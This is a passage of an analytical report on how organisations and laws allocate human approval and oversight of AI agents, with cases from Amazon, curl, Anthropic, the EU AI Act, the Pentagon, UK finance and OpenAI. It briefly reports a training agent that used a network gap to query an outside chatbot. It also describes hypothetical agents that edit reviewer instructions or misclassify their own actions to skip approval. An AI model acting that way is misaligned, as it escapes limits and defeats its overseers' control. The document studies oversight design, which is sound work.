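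Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The last two statements can both be true, since an engineer could, for example, cause an outage by following bad advice from a chatbot.

Both accounts of the rule could also be largely accurate. In Rogelberg's summary of the internal email, the sign-off was to be introduced at a meeting, so a senior manager may have proposed it without the company adopting it. Either way, the episode isn't good evidence that Amazon changed who approves code.

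A rule like this could easily fail for the usual reason, that reviewers don't have enough time. If one senior engineer has to approve the work of four juniors who each open ten changes a day, spending 30 minutes on each change would take 20 hours a day. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, cites a finding by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, that approval by boards outside the team delayed releases without making them fail less often. A senior colleague who knows the code should do better than an outside board, but only if they have time to read the changes.

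### When curl stopped paying for reports

Some projects have instead cut the number of submissions they have to review. The project behind Curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people who found security flaws in the tool. Xu and colleagues report that it ended these payments in January 2026, after a flood of AI-generated reports took up reviewers' attention without giving them anything to act on.

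A reward can attract many bad reports when software makes them quick to write. In an invented example, a report has a 1% chance of earning $500, so its expected value is $5. Hardly anyone would spend ten hours writing a report for that, but $5 is a good return if software can write it in two minutes. The maintainers may need an hour to show that the flaw doesn't exist, so they lose far more than the sender gains.

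Ending the payments discourages such reports before anyone has to read them, but it also removes a reason for skilled people to spend ten hours looking for a real flaw. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes another approach, used by the Pi project, of automatically closing pull requests from people who aren't already trusted. This keeps authority with the maintainers and gives a good deal of it to whoever decides whom to trust, but the maintainers may not consider an excellent fix from a newcomer.

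### Who instructs the automated reviewer

Companies that want the extra code have to speed up checking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before anyone can merge them. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs that later caused failures on claude.ai if it had checked every change, according to a passage from the company's *When AI builds itself* quoted on the website skybrian.

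Those bugs had got past whatever checks the company used at the time, so catching a third of them would have been a real improvement. But the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds, which matters if the approver has stopped reading the code. The company's engineers wrote the code in that test, and Claude may be more likely to overlook mistakes in code it wrote itself.

An automated reviewer can also do some of the approving. Osmani explains in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can leave the final approval of borderline actions to a separate reviewer agent.

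Somebody still has to tell such a reviewer what to look for. In an example on Anthropic's training page, written instructions reserve the label "Important" for findings that would break the software, leak data or breach a policy. They also limit the reviewer to five minor points, require a count of the rest, and tell it to ignore certain generated files. The count is a sensible precaution because it lets an engineer see that the reviewer left something out, which the investigators at U.S. Bank could not see. It would not include faults in the ignored files.

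Whoever writes these instructions influences every later change, and that person could be quite junior. If the instructions are in the same repository as the code, a programmer or an agent could propose a one-line edit that makes the reviewer ignore another folder, and a busy colleague might approve it as housekeeping. A company can guard against this by requiring a senior owner to approve changes to the instructions. These changes should be rare enough for the owner to read each one.

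## Governing AI agents inside institutions

A software company can mostly decide who approves changes to an automated reviewer's instructions. For some decisions, such as acting on a facial recognition match or fielding an autonomous weapon, the law or official policy restricts who can decide. Some of these rules require a senior person, some require a competent person, and others require only a human.

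### What the rules require of the person who decides

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people claiming benefits. A company that supplies such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The company must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

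The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but otherwise leaves it free to organise its own staff. It sets no minimum rank, so a junior caseworker could oversee a system that affects thousands of people, provided they know enough and can overrule it. It's less clear whether someone has enough authority if they need a supervisor's permission to overrule the system, as hotline staff in Allegheny County did for the highest scores.

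The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

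The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, and its definition of AI probably leaves out simple rules that people wrote by hand. A formula like Robodebt's or a list of codes like Cigna's might therefore be exempt from the oversight duties, however many people it affected.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match is most likely to lead to someone being detained.

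Two confirmations might not have helped Robert Williams in Detroit, because both would have relied on the same blurry image. Another part of Article 26 would probably do more. It bars police from making a decision that harms someone legally based solely on a match from recorded footage, similar to the rule Detroit adopted. For some searches of recorded footage, police also need permission from a judge or a comparable authority within 48 hours. But they don't need permission to initially identify a suspect from facts linked to the crime, which seems to describe the search that led to Williams.

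The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, *Directive 3000.09*, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It sets the seniority of decision-makers for only some decisions. Under the January 2023 version, a group of very senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using these weapons, but it doesn't specify how senior they must be.

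The directive probably doesn't cover a tool like Maven, which recommends targets to people. It applies to weapon systems, and it treats a weapon as only semi-autonomous if a person selects the target. If a planner chose a building from Maven's list, the missile used to strike it would therefore not normally need the senior review, even if the planner spent only ten seconds choosing. The usual rules on who can approve a strike would still apply.

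Britain's senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, also sets how senior the responsible person must be. Each senior manager has a document listing the parts of the business they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those parts, regulators can punish the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager doesn't have to approve individual cases. For trading algorithms, the regime also addresses competence by requiring the firm to certify that whoever approves an algorithm's deployment is fit for the job.

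Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is the only one of these rules written specifically for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and to require human approval at certain checkpoints, such as before the agent permanently deletes data or makes a payment. It also recommends checking that the human oversight works. The organisation decides how senior the approver should be.

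| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers' competence, training and authority; two people for some biometric matches | The overseers' rank |
| Directive 3000.09 | The rank of those who approve new autonomous weapons | The rank of those who use them, and probably any software that only recommends targets |
| UK senior managers regime | A named senior person for each area of the business | Who decides individual cases |
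| Singapore's framework | Human approval at checkpoints | The approver's rank, and whether to follow the framework at all |

None of these rules seems to limit how many cases one person can handle. The approver who has 36 seconds for each of 600 candidates could be senior, competent, well trained and entitled to reject every one. The AI Act requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator could object that this oversight isn't. But according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), effective oversight remains difficult to define, and testing for compliance will be complex.

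### Two objections to putting a human in charge

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. Green argues that these policies can make things worse by legitimising faulty systems, because a government can defend such a system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

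People do sometimes catch a machine's errors. Allegheny's hotline staff and the lung radiologists did, helped by evidence that didn't come from the machine. These cases limit Green's objection but don't refute it, because an agency could still find out in advance whether its own staff have such evidence and the time to use it.

Weak oversight is better than none if the person overseeing the computer can listen to someone who says it is wrong and act on what they hear, and if the oversight doesn't replace a better safeguard. Anthropic's testers refused some dangerous commands, for example, but the classifier blocked far more. A company that kept the permission prompts and skipped the classifier because a human was already checking would have been much less safe.

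Public approval could also be slow, and it makes little sense for a private company's coding agent. Green's demand for evidence is easier to apply widely. An organisation could plant 100 faulty cases among real ones, and remove any that staff missed before they did harm. If staff caught only 14, managers couldn't honestly call the staff a safeguard.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

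The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself, partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also faulted Uber for doing too little to counter the inattention that is likely when people supervise a machine and rarely have to intervene.

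The driver could have watched the road, so it isn't unfair to assign the driver some blame. In the six civilian cases described earlier, the consequences fell mainly on companies, governments and a few senior people, not on the clerks or doctors who signed. Perhaps people focus on the nearest person after a single visible accident, but on a policy when an inquiry covers thousands of cases. Employers may also discipline or dismiss operators without any public record, so public cases may understate the problem.

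Organisations could make blame fairer by recording the conditions of each approval, including the operator's caseload that day and the evidence on the screen. It would be hard to hold an operator responsible for missing a fault if they handled 400 cases that day and the screen hid the relevant evidence, but much easier if they had four cases and could see it.

### Choosing what people have to check

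There is little research on which arrangements work. Only 4 of the 120 papers that Espinal Maya reviewed deal with how organisations divide tasks between people and AI. Most of what follows is therefore inferred from the theory and the cases, and organisations should test it before relying on it.

The simplest option is to cap how many actions agents can propose at the number reviewers have time to check. Capping works better for agents' actions than for alerts like U.S. Bank's, because usually nothing happens when an agent doesn't act, whereas a suspicious transaction has already taken place whether or not anyone sees the alert. The cap also has to limit the size of each proposal, since an agent that can open only a few pull requests a day could put ten changes in each.

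A cap removes most of the benefit of agents, so organisations will usually want to let some actions through with less checking. They could base the approval threshold on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. An agent's own confidence is a poor basis, because the agent can be confident and wrong. As with trading limits, the threshold needs to apply to totals as well as single actions.

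Thresholds can also change as the organisation learns how reliable the software is. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models an organisation that has both an AI's recommendation and one from a process it has already validated. What it does is a weighted average:

action = d × AI's recommendation + (1 − d) × validated recommendation

The number d, between 0 and 1, measures how much authority the AI has. Suppose the AI suggests a credit limit of $10,000 and the bank's older method suggests $6,000. If d is 0.25, the customer gets $7,000. The organisation raises or lowers d according to the evidence, and treats the AI's stated confidence as separate from its record.

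In Dixon's simulations, adjusting d this way worked best when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved straight back towards the validated method worked better. So an organisation with reason to think its agents are bad should probably cut their authority at once instead of waiting for a sophisticated system to detect the problem.

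The averaging doesn't work for many of the actions that worry people most, such as making a phone call or deleting an account, because an agent can't do them in part. For those, the organisation could vary the share of actions that need approval. It should keep auditing even when things go well. Suppose 1% of 1,900 daily actions are faulty. Auditing 2% of all actions would find a fault every two or three days on average, assuming the auditors recognise it. If managers cut the audits to 0.2% because the agents seem reliable, they would find one about every 26 days and would be slow to notice if the agents got worse.

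Senior people can also approve rules instead of individual cases. For example, a manager might let an agent refund up to $50 whenever a delivery is more than a week late. If the manager spends ten hours examining that rule and it settles 10,000 cases, the average is 3.6 seconds per case. Ten hours could be plenty of time to decide whether the rule is sensible, even though that average is almost as low as the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna. A low average time per case is a useful sign of perfunctory approval only when each case needs its own judgement.

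A bad rule harms everyone it applies to, as Robodebt's did. Before approving a rule, the manager could test it on a few hundred past cases whose correct outcomes are known. The approval could also expire after a year, for the same reason that approval of an old military target should lapse. Neither precaution helps if the manager renews the approval without reviewing the rule, and Knight Capital's yearly certification suggests that this is a real risk.

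### Two thousand actions a day

Suppose a bank's AI agents take 2,000 actions a day on customers' accounts, and the bank sorts the actions by how much harm they could do.

| Kind of action | Number a day | Who checks | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as correcting an address | 1,900 | Auditors look at a random 2%, or 38, afterwards | 6.3 hours, at 10 minutes each |
| Uncertain, such as refunding a disputed fee | 90 | Operators, before the action | 15 hours, at 10 minutes each |
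| Irreversible, such as sending a large sum abroad | 10 | A senior manager, before the action | 5 hours, at 30 minutes each |

The checks take about 26 hours of staff time a day, whereas checking all 2,000 actions for ten minutes each would take 333. Operators have real authority over the 90 cases because they have time to look at them and can refuse. The senior manager has the same authority over the ten most serious cases. This looks like a sensible division of work.

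Suppose ten of the 1,900 "reversible" actions can't be undone. The bank might have classed changing a customer's phone number as reversible, because anyone can type the old number back in. But the bank sends security codes to that number, so if a fraudster persuades an agent to change it, the customer's money could be gone long before anybody restores the old one.

Each of the ten actions has a 2% chance of being audited, so the chance that auditors see at least one of them on a given day is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If they recognise the problem in only half of the ones they see, the chance of discovering it falls to about 10%.

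If the same mistake recurs every day, the auditors will eventually find it. The chance that they have seen it at least once is about 64% after a five-day week and about 98% after 20 working days. But on average, the mistake happens 50 times before it turns up in the sample, which may be acceptable for a misspelt address but not for an emptied bank account.

Solving this with more audits would take a lot of time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten on the first day, the bank would have to audit about 26% of the reversible actions, or 494 audits, which would take 82 hours.

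Examining how the bank sorts the actions would be more efficient. If agents can take 60 kinds of action, someone could spend ten minutes on each, asking what would happen if a dishonest person requested it. This would take ten hours, and the bank would need to repeat it only for new or changed kinds. The auditors could also review at least one example of every kind each day. If all ten misclassified actions are phone number changes, they would then see one on the first day.

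The sorting rule is therefore itself a consequential decision, and it needs a senior owner who approves every change. The agents shouldn't be able to edit the rule or choose how to classify their own actions. Otherwise an agent trying to finish a task could call an action reversible to avoid waiting for approval.

The sorting rule also needs a senior owner because it can easily be used to move decisions to junior staff without anyone noticing. Suppose the agents' work doubles, so that the senior manager has 20 irreversible actions to review each day, which takes ten hours. The bank could hire another senior manager or cap the agents' output. It could also relabel ten of the 20 as "uncertain", which would cut the senior manager's work back to five hours and add only 100 minutes to the operators'. The organisation chart and the rule that a senior manager approves every irreversible action would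 stay the same, but operators would be deciding ten irreversible actions a day, with a third of the time the senior manager had for each.

That could sometimes be the right choice, for instance if operators have become good at judging these cases. The delegation should then be open, with a record of who made it and why. The person whose workload it reduces probably shouldn't be the only one to approve it.

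### Reviews at OpenAI

AI companies face the same problem with their own agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the company controls a new model from training to release. A detailed summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages. Researchers train and test the model in isolation, then employees use it for real work, then the public gets access. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review between stages.

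OpenAI says it uses strict controls during research partly because training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. In one project, it had 10,000 agents work on a single mathematical problem. A review between stages lets people focus on a few decisions that affect everything afterwards, much as the Pentagon's senior review does for autonomous weapons. The move to the second stage seems especially important, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code.

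Senior people make the main decisions. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs before release, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. 日本時事新聞 reports that, according to the November account, the advisory group *may* examine the decisions at each stage, so it might not examine all of them.

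Senior reviewers can still approve a model without understanding it. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss could refuse to sign until a subordinate produced verifiable evidence, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* seems to aim for something similar. It argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing this kind of training for their most advanced models. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI admits that making such arguments equally rigorous for AI will be difficult. Until it can do so, its reviewers may have to accept evidence that is incomplete and slow to check.

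The leaders who decide whether to release a model also want the company to succeed, so it matters who else can examine the model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of results. These assessments should be more independent than an audit by the team that approved the model, although the assessors still depend on OpenAI for access.

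Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose an incident publicly. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, so neither a junior employee who wants to publish nor a manager who wants to keep the incident quiet can settle the matter alone.

### The right to stop

An operator who can't review everything an agent does may still notice when something is going wrong. Letting the operator stop the agent without asking permission is therefore valuable, as it would have been at Knight Capital.

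At OpenAI, deciding to stop a training job may have taken longer than stopping it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to check three minutes later. The company stopped the job only after two and a half hours.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. An agent that acts every five seconds would take about seven more actions in that time, compared with 1,800 in two and a half hours. But a faster switch would have saved little time if people spent most of the two and a half hours working out what had happened and whether to intervene, because the 35 seconds start only after they decide.

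OpenAI has partly dealt with this by letting software decide when to intervene. The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) says that the models that monitor other models can raise an alert or pause a job themselves, depending on the risk. If the control system fails, the jobs it controls stop by default. Authority to stop a job has thus moved partly to the machine and to whoever sets its thresholds. This is easier to justify than giving a machine authority to act, because wrongly pausing a training job usually wastes only time and money.

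The right to stop an AI system can become disruptive when many people have it. If each of 50 operators wrongly stops the system on 2% of days, at least one of them will do so on 64% of days. Managers who lose that much time will be tempted to take the right away. It would be better to let an operator stop only the agent or the kind of action they are worried about, and to keep a complete shutdown for a smaller group. Restarting should need a second person, so that someone facing a deadline can't do it alone.

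An organisation should also expect some unnecessary stops. If it punishes operators for every one, they will hesitate when a stop is needed. But stopping isn't always safe. An agent halted halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave doctors without them, and troops under fire may need an agent to keep working. In those cases, operators need to know in advance how to stop it safely and what to use instead.

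### Making a senior person answer for the system

Senior managers are more likely to put money or effort into good checks if they are harmed when the checks fail. In Aghion and Tirole's model, harm to outsiders doesn't affect the superior, but liability would make the superior bear some of it. A manager whose career could end over a wrongly emptied account has more reason to examine the sorting rule or hire a second reviewer.

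Britain's regime has occasionally worked this way for technology. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many couldn't use their accounts afterwards. The PRA found that Abarca hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its main supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. He was responsible for finding out whether the supplier's assurances were reliable, though he didn't have to inspect every line of code.

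The same approach would suit AI agents. A senior manager can't reasonably answer for each of 2,000 daily actions, but can answer for how the organisation sorts them, how many cases each operator has and how often auditors check, because the manager controls these things. If all three were sound and an operator still approved an obviously bad payment, it would be fair to ask the operator why.

Liability can have bad effects too. A manager who fears punishment may insist on approving everything and then approve most of it without looking. Or the manager may give the title to somebody junior, as Wells Fargo did with its document signers. Rules should therefore require the responsible person to have the budget and authority to change the system, which a job title alone doesn't establish.

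Managers may also prefer not to know about problems if knowing exposes them to more blame. Regulators could discourage managers from cancelling tests, as U.S. Bank's managers did, by treating a failure to test as a breach in itself and being more lenient with managers who find a fault, report it and pay to fix it.
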